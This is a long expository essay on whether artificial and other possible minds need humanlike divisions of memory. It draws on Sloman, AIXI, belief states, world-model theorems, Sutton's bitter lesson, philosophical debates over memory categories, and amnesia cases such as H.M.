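This idea is usually called the "space of possible minds", a name the philosopher Aaron Sloman introduced in his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He wanted researchers to compare different kinds of behaving system instead of sorting the world into things with minds and things without them. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) describes Sloman's plan as surveying what different minds can do, then exploring the mechanisms that might explain it.

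In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) explained the method in terms of two spaces. Design space contains the possible architectures, and niche space contains the sets of requirements and constraints that an architecture might have to meet. A marsh tit's niche, for example, includes finding hundreds of hidden seeds, while a sparrow's includes reproducing a song it heard months ago. The researcher's task is to work out which designs suit which niches. Sloman expected the answer to be an analysis of trade-offs in most cases, and he doubted that any one architecture would be the right one.

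Sloman applied the method to the difference between reactive and deliberative agents. In a purely reactive agent, every response occurs as soon as its trigger is present, unless another reaction blocks it. The agent cannot represent several possible actions and compare them before acting. He suggested that insects may work this way, and that their inflexibility does no harm if they are well matched to their niche. A deliberative agent does compare possible actions, so it needs a temporary store to hold them during the comparison. By this reasoning, certain niches require some form of working memory, and a mind in a simpler niche could do without it.

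Sloman also questioned whether the requirements of a niche always divide into distinct capabilities that distinct components could serve. Simulated evolution sometimes produces neural networks that control robots successfully but that nobody can understand. A capable agent might likewise remember facts, skills and events without having an identifiable store for any of them.

Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, took up Sloman's phrase and included in the space extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. He was mainly interested in consciousness, and thought that aspects of it which occur together in humans could occur separately in other minds, so that an AI might be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering. The same could be true of memory. A person who can recall events can normally also learn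 facts and skills, but that alone doesn't show that a mind with one of these abilities must have the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a more sweeping version of the argument. His map of possible minds, which Yampolskiy reproduces, puts all humans in a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and minds in general fill the rest. Yudkowsky warned against generalising about all possible minds, because a single exception makes a claim about all of them false. There are about two to the power of a trillion minds even among those that a trillion bits can specify.

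But the number of possible minds proves little about their architecture. Yampolskiy shows that the space of minds is infinite by imagining a mind with a favourite number, then copying it endlessly, each time with the next number as the favourite. These minds differ in one piece of knowledge but have the same architecture. An infinite class can also be subject to strict laws. Infinitely many programs can sort a list by comparing two items at a time, but none can guarantee to sort ten items in fewer than 22 comparisons. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 21 comparisons can distinguish only about 2.1 million. The size of the space of minds therefore leaves open whether similar laws apply to memory.

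### AIXI, an agent with a single record

A specific counterexample would be more convincing than many unspecified ones. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter supplied one in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that aims to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it knows nothing about in advance.

AIXI keeps a complete record of its actions, observations and rewards. Before each action, it considers every computer program that, given the same actions as input, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards in the record. Each such program is a hypothesis about how the environment works. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, according to the rule

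weight of a program = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

so a program of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits. It then uses all the weighted programs to predict the results of every possible course of action up to some future time, takes the first step of the best one, adds the outcome to its record and starts again.

Nothing in this definition corresponds to the four human kinds of memory. If AIXI were driving a car, it would have no stored fact that red means stop and no stored skill of braking. At each moment it would work out from the whole record what tends to happen at red lights and what to do. AIXI is a formal version of the agent with a complete log of its life, and it confirms that logic alone does not require separate kinds of memory. But AIXI does have unlimited memory, so it does not support the idea that a capable agent could do without memory.

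The standard reply is that no computer could run AIXI. Some programs never finish, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so no machine can complete the list of programs that fit the record. Hutter defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a set length and stops each one after a set time. But the work for each decision doubles with each bit added to the length limit. For programs of 100 bits, far too short to describe a realistic environment, a computer that tested a billion billion of them each second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

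In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues described a version of AIXI that ran on ordinary computers and learned simple games, including a form of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only part of the maze. To make the computation feasible, they restricted the hypotheses to those that predict the next symbol from a fixed number of recent ones. The agent needed a short window of recent history and a table of counts showing what had followed each recent pattern. Limited resources thus led to a division of memory that only partly matches the human one. The window loosely resembles working memory and the table loosely resembles semantic memory, but neither lets the agent look up a single event from long ago.

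### Belief states and the least an agent must remember

Engineers who study control under uncertainty use the term *belief state* for the probability of each possible state of the world, given everything an agent has seen and done so far. An agent that knows how its world works can act as well from its belief state as from its complete history, provided that success depends only on what happens from now on.

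Suppose an agent enters a corridor and sees an arrow that points left or right, each half of the time. Ten steps later it comes to a junction, where there is food on the side the arrow indicated. The agent gets one attempt, and the junction always looks the same. An agent without memory can only turn left with some fixed probability *q*. Its chance of finding the food is

½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*) = ½

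whatever the value of *q*. An agent that stores one bit, for left or right, finds the food every time. A full recording of the walk would not improve on this.

If the signs are unreliable, the belief state is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent sees three arrows, each independently correct 80 percent of the time. Each left arrow multiplies the odds in favour of left by four, and each right arrow divides them by four. If the odds start even, two left arrows and one right arrow make them four to one, so the probability that the food is on the left is 80 percent. The agent needs to remember only how many more left arrows than right arrows it has seen, not their order.

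The stored bit in the simple version is hard to classify as a type of human memory. It comes from a single event, like an episodic memory, but contains no information about when or where the agent saw the arrow. The agent holds it briefly for use in its current task, as in working memory. The bit could also be stored outside the agent. For example, an agent could walk along the left wall after seeing a left arrow, then turn towards whichever wall is beside it at the junction, so that its position stores the bit.

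Chance can sometimes replace memory as well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to take different actions in two situations that look identical to it. If it acts only on what it currently sees, and always responds to the same sight in the same way, it never reaches its goal. An agent that chooses at random eventually reaches the goal, because there is no deadline. In the corridor, where the agent has only one attempt, choosing at random gives it a one-half chance of success.

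The belief state depends on what the agent will have to do. If someone at the junction might ask which way the second of the three arrows pointed, a count is no longer enough. If any question about the corridor might come up, the agent has to remember the whole walk. An agent that doesn't yet know the rules of its world also has to keep track of the possible ones, which may take much more storage. AIXI, the extreme case, considers every computable world possible, so no fixed-size summary would be sufficient. This is consistent with Brown's argument for keeping episodes.

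### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Belief states concern an agent's memory of its past, but an agent also needs general knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, which an observer can recover from its choices. For such agents, the result refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent could do without an internal model because the world is its own best model and the agent can keep looking at it.

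Here a *world model* is an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, given each state and action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Under the theorem, the information may be present only in the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, without a separate component to hold it.

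The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the complete state of the environment, and chooses without randomness. Its competence is measured by *n*, the largest number of sub-goals in the sequences it can handle, and δ, its failure rate. Its chance of achieving any goal of length *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

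In the proof, the agent has to choose between two outcomes. Suppose a sticky door opens on 80 percent of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this tells the agent to make the door open either more than seven times in ten pushes or at most seven times, and to signal its choice with its first action. A fully competent agent chooses "more than seven", which has a probability of about 68 percent. If the dividing line is eight, it chooses "at most eight", which has a probability of about 62 percent. Because the agent's choice changes when the line reaches eight out of ten, the researcher can infer that the door opens on about 80 percent of pushes. The researcher can repeat this for every state and action, and longer sequences give more precise estimates.

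Richens and colleagues proved that for a transition with true probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the sticky door and a failure rate of 10 percent, this is about 0.085 when *n* is 50 and about 0.019 when *n* is 1,000. In an experiment with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's competence assumption. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

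The theorem does not extend to myopic agents, which care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem therefore supports a claim about the general knowledge of agents that pursue long-term goals, not about everything one might call a mind.

The theorem implies much less about memory systems. A model of how often doors open is general knowledge, and the theorem does not require the agent to remember any particular door or day. Unlike the agent in the corridor, this agent sees the complete state of the environment, so it never has to remember a cue that has disappeared. It may have to remember which sub-goals it has already achieved, but the definition of an agent allows its choices to depend on its whole history and leaves open how it stores that history.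 The probabilities also never change, so the theorem gives no reason to combine slow and fast learning rates, as complementary learning systems theory proposes. Richens and colleagues note that they proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of their environment, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The second extension does not show that agents need memory, because of the kind of goals used in the proof. These goals have no deadline, and they refer to the true state of the world even when the agent cannot see it, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The best strategy is to make one well-informed choice at the start and then move at random, ignoring further observations. This requires knowledge of probabilities but no record of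 what the agent has seen. Cifuentes observes that the result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and might fail if they had deadlines.

### Biological limits as explanations

Sloman mentions weight, physical size, speed and energy consumption as constraints on a human-like mind. If a feature of human memory exists because of a limit that applies only to animals, we have less reason to expect it in other minds. Researchers have proposed such explanations for several features, but the evidence varies widely in strength.

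The best-supported explanation for part of the human layout is that neurons are slow. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while a person can recognise a word or a face in about half a second. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that this leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. A brain that checked a million memories one after another, at five milliseconds each, would take well over an hour to find the right one. Human memory must therefore search in parallel, with a cue acting on many stored traces at once. A computer can check a million short entries in a fraction of a second, so slowness would not force an artificial mind to search in parallel. But slow neurons do not explain why humans have several kinds of memory.

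Energy may explain why brains use few active neurons to represent each experience, and why they are selective about what they store. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy to keep only about 1 percent of its neurons strongly active at the same time. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki found in 2005 that fruit flies that had formed long-term memories died sooner when deprived of food and water. In 2013 Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat reported that starving flies stop forming one kind of long-term memory, and that forcing them to form it shortened their lives. These experiments show that the energy a lasting memory requires can affect whether an animal forms one. But energy may not be the only reason brains use few active neurons, because doing so also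 keeps similar memories apart, which would be useful even to a machine with unlimited energy.

Interference between memories and the difficulty of finding the right one explain forgetting more plausibly than the size of the skull does. There is also only weak evidence that skull size explains why people reduce experience to general knowledge. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from experiments on how quickly people learn and forget, that an adult retains about a billion bits. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses, or 100,000 for each of those bits. The comparison is rough, because many of the synapses do other work and a brain may need a large number of them to store one fact reliably, but it suggests that running out of room is not why people forget.

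Brains also cannot copy memories to each other, so people have to describe their experiences, and listeners have to decide whether to believe them. Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra proposed in 2018 that human episodic memory developed partly to support this kind of communication. A person who remembers seeing an event can claim more authority about it than someone who only knows that it happened. If so, minds that could exchange verifiable records would have less use for a sense of having been there. The evidence is indirect, and it fits the human sense of reliving an event better than the bare ability to recall one, since that ability could also help a solitary animal.

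Finally, evolution has to work with the anatomy it has already produced. Sloman suspected that no change of environment could turn a frog's egg into a giraffe, and that even evolution might have to go back to a simpler form first. Mammals, birds and reptiles inherited a brain region corresponding to the hippocampus from a common ancestor, and in many of them it is involved in navigation. This may explain why human memories of events are closely connected with places. There is good evidence that the region is inherited, but a designer starting from scratch might also choose to organise memories by place, because things that happen in the same place are often related.

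Nobody has shown that any of these limits produced the division between semantic and episodic memory. The limits explain some details of human memory better than its overall layout.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a different reason to doubt that artificial minds should copy the human layout. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years of AI research, search and learning, two general methods that use increasing computing power, had beaten methods based on human knowledge.

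Many chess researchers tried to capture how strong players understand the game, but the program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's examples, building in human ideas usually helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but held back progress later as computers became cheaper. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to design by hand, and that researchers should build in only the methods that let an agent discover that complexity for itself.

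A designer who gives an agent separate memory stores for facts, events and skills may be repeating the mistake of the chess researchers. An agent that learns for itself what to store and how to retrieve it might do better, given enough experience and computing power. Sutton's history is a good reason to take this possibility seriously, but it is a generalisation from a few fields, and none of his main cases compared one memory layout with another.

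Brooks replied in the same year that successful learning systems contain a lot of human design. Image-recognition networks, for example, are built to detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture without learning it separately for every position. The programs that Sutton admired also divide their memory. A Go program such as AlphaGo keeps lasting knowledge in the weights of its networks and builds a temporary tree of possible moves for the current position, a division its designers could find useful without imitating human memory.

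Sutton himself later proposed a common design for intelligent agents in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022). It has four components, one each to summarise the agent's experience so far into its current state, select actions, estimate how well things are going, and predict the results of actions. He therefore accepts that agents may share a basic architecture. But he divides it by what each part contributes to a decision, whereas the human categories divide memories by what they are about and how a person can use them. Knowledge of facts could affect all four of his components, and there is no separate component for past events.

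### Whether possible designs are also likely

AIXI shows that a mind without separate kinds of memory is possible in principle, but predicting what real minds will be like requires knowing which designs are practical. Yampolskiy acknowledges that a mind with infinite computing resources could solve any problem by trying every possibility, while one with limited resources has to use shortcuts that give good enough solutions. Many possible designs would be too slow to be useful, and others would be out of reach of both evolution and human engineers.

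Language models are the most obvious evidence that minds with a different history can be capable. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, describes animal intelligence as a single point in a large space, produced by pressure to survive and reproduce. Companies train language models to imitate human text, complete tasks and please users, and a model starts each conversation from fixed weights, whereas an animal learns continuously. These differences make a different memory layout more likely. But Karpathy notes that the models remain rooted in human intelligence because they learn from human writing. If a model organises its memory as people do, it may have picked up that layout from us, so it would be weaker evidence for a general law than an unrelated mind with a similar layout.

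Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls the underlying problem a sample of one, since humans are the only accepted example of general intelligence. He proposes counting a property as necessary only if an agent without it could not become competent in some substantial class of tasks. The standard is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what agents unlike humans could do, which a sample of one does not reveal. Sigma's single long-term memory shows that one store can do the work of two in a running program, although nobody has shown that it can do so across the full range of human abilities.

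An artificial agent's memory might face different constraints from a brain's. Suppose an agent reads and writes a million words a day and keeps them all. After ten years, its log would contain about 3.65 billion words and take up roughly 22 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, so the agent would have little reason to discard its past to save space. But rereading the log before every decision would take about an hour each time, even at a million words a second. The agent would need an index, summaries or some other way to find what matters without reading everything. Ample storage removes one reason for dividing memory but not the need for fast search, and there are many ways to speed up search besides sorting memories into facts, events and skills.

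## The argument that the memory types are the wrong categories

Someone who asks whether an octopus has episodic memory assumes that the term refers to something definite in humans, which the octopus either shares or lacks. Both positions described so far rest on this assumption and differ only on how widely the human divisions apply. Several philosophers and psychologists reject the assumption, arguing that the usual types group processes that have little in common or split processes that belong together, which makes the question about the octopus badly posed.

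### Memory as a natural kind

A *natural kind* is a grouping whose members are alike for some underlying reason, so what scientists learn about some members is a good guide to the rest. Gold is a natural kind, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for all of them. Jewels are not a natural kind, because diamonds are crystals of carbon, pearls come from oysters and amber is fossil resin, and a discovery about one is a poor guide to the others. The philosopher Patricia Churchland wondered in 1986 whether memory might be like jewels, and Michaelian (2011), in *Is memory a natural kind?*, argues that memory is not a natural kind.

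Michaelian uses Marr's three levels to test whether two forms of memory belong to the same kind. They do only if they are significantly, though not necessarily perfectly, similar in their task, their procedure for carrying it out and the physical implementation of that procedure. He thinks semantic and episodic memory meet this test. Both make information from the past available again, in manageable amounts and in time to be useful. Their procedures and brain mechanisms are very similar, and amnesia affects both. He concludes that declarative memory is plausibly a natural kind.

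Michaelian thinks most nondeclarative memory fails the test because it doesn't process information at all. Suppose a woman remembers that every day this week has been warm, infers that today will be warm too, and leaves home without a sweater. Any explanation of her behaviour has to mention the information she had stored, because it affected what she did only through her reasoning. In eyeblink conditioning, by contrast, a person comes to blink at a tone that has regularly preceded a puff of air. Training changes the reflex pathway, and the changed pathway produces the blink. Saying that the pathway also stores a rule about tones and puffs would add nothing to the explanation. Michaelian exempts priming from this argument and leaves the status of working memory open.

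The argument is convincing for reflexes but less so for skills. A practised driver adjusts the clutch to the slope of the road and the weight of the load, which looks more like using information than like a modified reflex. The argument also does not apply to procedural memory in cognitive architectures, where the program stores rules. If Michaelian is right about people, human procedural memory and Soar's procedural memory are different kinds of memory despite sharing a name.

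His test is also very strict about other minds because it requires a similar implementation. Michaelian uses it to exclude digital computers, because human memory has to select what to forget and computer memory does not, and because nobody could predict the distortions of human memory from a computer's errors. That was a fair description of computer filing systems in 2011. But an artificial agent that selects what to discard and retrieves entries by their similarity to a cue has much more in common with a person, and might differ mainly in its hardware. Michaelian allows that one could compare systems by their tasks alone. That looser test is more useful for minds in general, since the strict one could exclude an animal that remembered just as people do but with a very different brain.

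The psychologist Stanley Klein defined memory more narrowly, proposing that only recall with a sense of reliving counts. His main example was R.B., a patient who temporarily lost that sense. R.B. could still picture himself as a child on a beach with his family, but it felt like looking at a photograph of somebody else's holiday, so by Klein's criterion he was not remembering. Michaelian (2015) objects in *Opening the doors of memory* that this puts R.B. in the same group as someone who merely imagines a beach, although R.B.'s images came from his own experience. Michaelian requires only that a person encode, store and retrieve some content, which includes facts and events but excludes skills. His criterion is also more practical, because researchers can check whether an octopus or a program retrieves what it stored, but have no agreed way to check whether it relives anything.

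### Knowing how and knowing that

Michaelian takes the split between declarative and nondeclarative memory as established, and says that his conclusion depends on it. De Brigard (2019) disputes the split in *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems*. Cohen and Squire linked it to Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that, and some philosophers have since cited research on amnesia as proof that skill does not depend on knowledge of facts. De Brigard replies that amnesic patients, including H.M., have learned some new facts and failed to learn some new skills.

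One of his cases is D.A., a patient with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. In 2010, Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught him to use unfamiliar tools they had built from a children's construction toy. Each tool did one job, such as moving a plastic wheel along a path. During training, D.A. was about as quick as healthy participants. But when a researcher handed him a tool after a short distraction and asked him to show how to use it, he could not begin, whereas the healthy participants were right almost 80 percent of the time. In the third session, the researchers put the object each tool acted on in its proper place, and D.A. then did as well as everyone else.

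It is hard to say whether D.A. knew how to use the tools. The philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer took the case to show that a skill includes knowledge of facts, such as how to start. De Brigard doubts this too, because D.A.'s scores on most tests of factual memory did not rise as his performance improved. He concludes that "knowing how" is an everyday notion that doesn't match the procedural memory psychologists measure.

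The laboratory category of nondeclarative memory also has problems. In the weather prediction task, people learn by trial and error which cards tend to go with rain and which with sunshine. Amnesic patients can learn it, so researchers have treated it as a test of nondeclarative memory. But Karin Foerde and colleagues found in 2013 that delaying the feedback by a few seconds impaired the patients' learning, and few people would say that the delay stops the task from being a skill. In healthy people, the hippocampus is also active while they learn sequences of movements, even when they don't realise that there is a sequence.

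This evidence counts against the claim that each task depends on a single memory system, which is a stronger claim than that several systems exist. A learner who gets immediate feedback can link a choice directly to its result, but when feedback is delayed, the learner has to keep the choice in mind until the result arrives, which may involve the hippocampus. A defender of separate systems can therefore say that the delay changed which system the task depended on. De Brigard himself describes the evidence as messy and inconclusive.

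### Memories between episodic and semantic

Gentry and Buckner (2024), in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, argue that too many memories fall between episodic and semantic for the distinction to be sound. The content of a memory doesn't settle which type it is. The fact that Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 includes what happened, where and when, but nobody alive remembers the voyage. Even a memory about oneself may be semantic, as when an adult knows of a childhood accident only from relatives' stories.

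Ordinary remembering also produces many intermediate cases. As memories consolidate, they lose their context and come to resemble general knowledge, so a memory partway through has features of both types. A person's memory of family holiday dinners, for instance, may merge many evenings into one typical scene that still feels partly like reliving an event. People also build memories of events partly out of general knowledge. A driver who recalls stalling in the rain combines familiar concepts (junction, clutch, rain) with a few details specific to that day.

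Gentry and Buckner accept that a good category can have borderline cases. They use the philosopher Richard Boyd's account, in which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that an underlying mechanism tends to keep together. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look almost identical but are separate species, because different developmental mechanisms produce their appearance. Episodic and semantic memory might likewise be distinct if different mechanisms produced them. But they think the mechanisms overlap too. Cells in and around the hippocampus that map places also seem to represent the order of events, positions in a social hierarchy and relations between concepts. They argue that the brain has a general system for ordering things and moving among them, and that psychologists should replace the two types with a life cycle in which memories change form.

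Brain damage that impairs one type of memory and spares the other seems to contradict this argument. Gentry and Buckner respond that the damage seldom affects only one type, since patients with supposedly episodic losses often have subtle semantic losses too. The damage may also have blocked a route by which new information enters both types of memory.

Brain scans give this argument some support. In earlier studies, episodic and semantic retrieval had activated many of the same regions, but the tasks may have been poorly designed. Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026) aimed for a better comparison in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*. Forty people in a scanner recalled which brand name went with a logo, either from everyday knowledge or from pairings they had learned earlier in the experiment. Nautilus reports in *New Study Throws a Wrench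 in Our Understanding of Memory* that the researchers found no real difference in brain activity. The close match between the tasks makes this a fair test, but it also means that a participant could give the right brand name without recalling the moment of learning it, so the finding may not extend to vivid memories of events.

A more basic weakness of the argument from gradation is that a two-system theory also predicts intermediate memories. Complementary learning systems theory, one of the theories that Gentry and Buckner cite for the gradual change, has two systems. If a memory depends first on the hippocampus and later on the neocortex, it will depend on both partway through the change.

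The distinction between memory types could still be useful even if they shared a mechanism. At high enough pressure, water can change continuously from liquid to gas without boiling, and the same molecules and forces explain every stage of the change. Liquid and gas are still good categories because nearly all water in everyday conditions is clearly one or the other. Whether the memory types are good categories therefore depends largely on how common intermediate cases are. Gentry and Buckner expect many, but they base this on theories of consolidation and recall rather than a count.

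### Whether episodic memory exists

Some theories of remembering lead to eliminativism, the more radical conclusion that episodic memory is not a real category. *Eliminating episodic memory?* (Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll, 2024) describes how researchers have drifted towards this view, mostly without noticing. In 1983 Tulving proposed a dedicated system with its own store, which kept information about experienced events and added little to it. Later work tied remembering closely to imagining. Tulving's patient K.C., who could recall no event from his life, could not imagine his future either, and brain scans of healthy people showed much the same network of regions active during both.

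Many researchers now believe that a single system constructs scenes of both the past and the future from whatever information is available. If it works the same way for both, no part of it is specific to memory. People would still remember their pasts, but Andonovski and colleagues suggest that remembering would then resemble overlooking something, which people do even though the brain has no system for it.

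They think it is too early to accept this. The shared network is also active when people process the meanings of words or sense the state of their bodies, so its activity in both remembering and imagining doesn't prove that the two are one process. Brains also appear to keep separate traces of particular experiences. In rodents, researchers have identified groups of cells that store features of a learning episode and have shown that retrieval depends on them. In people, sleep appears to preserve the details of individual items as well as what the items have in common. Zhou and colleagues tested how people link related experiences, and only models with both separate and merged records could account for the results. Separate records helped with deliberate inference, and merged records helped people quickly recognise that two items were related.

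Most of the rodent experiments involve simple conditioning, so they may reveal little about memory for whole events. Still, traces distinguish remembering from imagining. A learner driver can imagine next week's test using any plausible mixture of past lessons, but to remember the first lesson, the learner needs information that comes from it. A mind that simulated scenes well but kept no such information could describe its past correctly only by luck or good guesswork. Andonovski and colleagues leave open whether the processes that preserve traces form one system, and mention that how integrated these processes are might depend on an individual's experience.

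### Component processes

An alternative to looking for the correct list of systems is to explain differences between memory tasks by different modes of processing. Some researchers took this approach during the 1980s and 1990s, while others proposed separate systems. An experiment by Mary Susan Weldon and Henry Roediger (1987) shows the appeal of the processing approach. People recalled pictures better than words, but when they later had to complete a word from a fragment, having seen the word helped more than having seen a picture. When the fragments came from pictures, having seen the pictures helped. The results may therefore depend on how well the processing at the test matches the processing during study, although the first two findings alone could suggest two systems.

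*Memory Systems, Processing Modes, and Components* (Cabeza and Moscovitch, 2013) proposes a middle ground, in which there are many small processing components and each memory task uses its own combination of them.

Suppose someone asks a driver, "Where did you stall on your first lesson?" The standard taxonomy classes answering this as retrieval from episodic memory. On a component account, the driver interprets the question and directs a search, recovers details that occurred together, forms an image of the junction, draws on general knowledge about cars, and checks that the memory is from the first lesson. Other questions use the same components in different proportions. The ratings below are a rough illustration, not measurements.

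| Task | Recovering linked details of one occasion | Imagery | General knowledge | Checking against the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did you stall on your first lesson? | High | High | Medium | High |
| Where do you usually stall? | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Where do learners usually stall? | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Imagine stalling in next week's test | Medium | High | High | None |

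The question about where the driver usually stalls asks for a general fact about oneself, which fits neither type neatly. *The shared and unique neural correlates of personal semantic, general semantic, and episodic memory* reports a brain-scanning study of 48 people that compared memory for such personal facts with memory for general facts and for events. The results suggested that the three lie on a spectrum, and were compatible with the idea that they all use the same elementary processes, such as imagery, spatial features and self-reflection, to different degrees.

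If this account is right, damage to one component should impair every task that relies on it, whatever type of memory the task is supposed to test. De Brigard's review reports that people with hippocampal damage also have difficulty telling complex scenes apart while looking at them, and holding combinations of items in working memory. The loss of a single component that binds details together could explain these problems as well as the amnesia. However, researchers could make the account fit any result by adding components, so they need to identify the components from one set of tasks and then predict performance on another.

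Shared components don't rule out separate systems either, since Sherry and Schacter's definition allows systems to share components. In 1994 Schacter and Tulving likewise described memory systems as having fuzzy boundaries and overlapping processes. A system that quickly records single events and one that slowly learns regularities could use the same imagery and search process, and still differ in learning speed and resistance to interference. But the more components two systems share, the harder it is to distinguish them from one system that works in two ways.

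Components may also be easier than systems to look for in other minds. A researcher could test whether an octopus links the details of a single occasion without first deciding what else episodic memory requires.

### Where the three positions part

The three positions lead to different expectations about brain damage, evolution and artificial systems.

| | Learning requires separate systems | The human layout is one design among many | The categories are mistaken |
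|---|---|---|---|
| Do abilities survive the loss of a system? | Poorly, because the remaining systems are unsuited to the task | Often, if another mechanism can do the task | Losses follow damaged components and cut across the usual types |
| Do unrelated lineages arrive at the same divisions? | Yes, if they face the same conflicting demands | Only sometimes, depending on ancestry and way of life | Some components recur, but in different combinations |
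| Do trained or engineered systems? | Yes, if they must both generalise and recall single events under tight limits | Not reliably, unless they copy humans | They show mixtures that the human labels describe badly |

Unrelated lineages are a better test of the first two positions than human brain damage, because common ancestry cannot explain a division that evolved twice. Among artificial systems, the strongest evidence would be a network that developed such a division without being designed to have it or trained on human writing.

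The third position is the hardest to refute because its supporters can describe almost any arrangement as a combination of components. The clearest evidence against it would be several lineages and machines independently dividing memory at the same point, with few intermediate cases. Each position could also be right about a different division. For example, any learner with limited resources might need both fast and slow learning, even if the line between episodic and semantic memory is blurred in humans and absent elsewhere.

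## What people can do after losing one kind of memory

Surgery, injury and disease sometimes leave a person almost without one memory system, and psychologists have followed some of these patients for decades. Their cases help test whether every human memory system is essential to intelligence, since losing an essential one would make a person less intelligent.

### H.M.

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., was a motor winder until epilepsy left him unable to work. In September 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the inner temporal lobe on both sides of H.M.'s brain, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. no longer recognised the hospital staff and could not find his way to the bathroom.

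*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes his condition in April 1955, when he gave the date as March 1953. His IQ was 112, up from 104 just before the operation, possibly because he was less drowsy. His memory quotient was only 67 (the average on both scales is 100). He once ate lunch with the psychologist Brenda Milner and half an hour later could not remember having eaten.

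Scoville had performed similar operations on other patients, most of whom had severe psychiatric illnesses. Seven of the ten patients in the study completed both tests.

| Patient | Extent of removal | Intelligence quotient | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Both sides, 8 cm | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Both sides, 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 |
| M.B. | Both sides, 8 cm | 78 | 60 |
| A.Z. | Both sides, 5 cm | 96 | 84 |
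| M.R. | Both sides, 5 cm | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | Both sides, 4 cm, stopping short of the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | Right side only, 9 cm | 93 | 90 |

The three patients with the worst amnesia (H.M., D.C. and M.B.) averaged 104 on intelligence tests and 66 on memory tests. They could hold a three-digit number in mind for several minutes, but forgot it as soon as something distracted them. Most of the psychiatric patients had been too disturbed for detailed testing before surgery, so H.M. provides the clearest comparison of intelligence before and after.

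Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, report that H.M.'s IQ had risen to 118 by 1962, while his memory quotient was 64. He also did well on a card-sorting test in which people have to work out the sorting rule from the examiner's responses, and the rule changes without warning. Afterwards he believed he had used the same rule throughout. Milner and colleagues suggest that his amnesia probably helped, because he quickly forgot a rule once it stopped working.

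Learning a route was much harder for H.M. Healthy people learned a maze with 28 choice points in fewer than 25 attempts, but he made no progress in 215. When the researchers cut the maze to 8 choice points, he still had learned little after 125 attempts. He eventually learned an even shorter version in 155 attempts and retained much of it over gaps of up to six days. But learning it didn't help him when he went back to the maze with 8 choice points.

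By contrast, H.M. improved at mirror drawing, although he did not remember doing the task before. He had to trace a line between two outlines of a star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. His time and errors fell within each session and over three days. Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, a textbook figure based on data published by John Gabrieli and colleagues in 1993, shows a similar improvement over three days, with follow-up sessions after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. He still had the skill at the last session.

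Milner's original study of mirror drawing had no comparison group, and later research found that H.M. started out worse than healthy people at such tasks. But other amnesic patients can also learn skills. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients and 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a moving target. All 28 patients learned normally.

H.M. could also still learn some facts, as De Brigard points out. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved to after his operation and lived in for eight years. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy on a coin and knew that he had been assassinated. Later scans showed that Scoville had removed less tissue than he thought, so some of this learning may have depended on what remained. It may also reflect slow learning outside the hippocampus, as complementary learning systems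 theory would predict.

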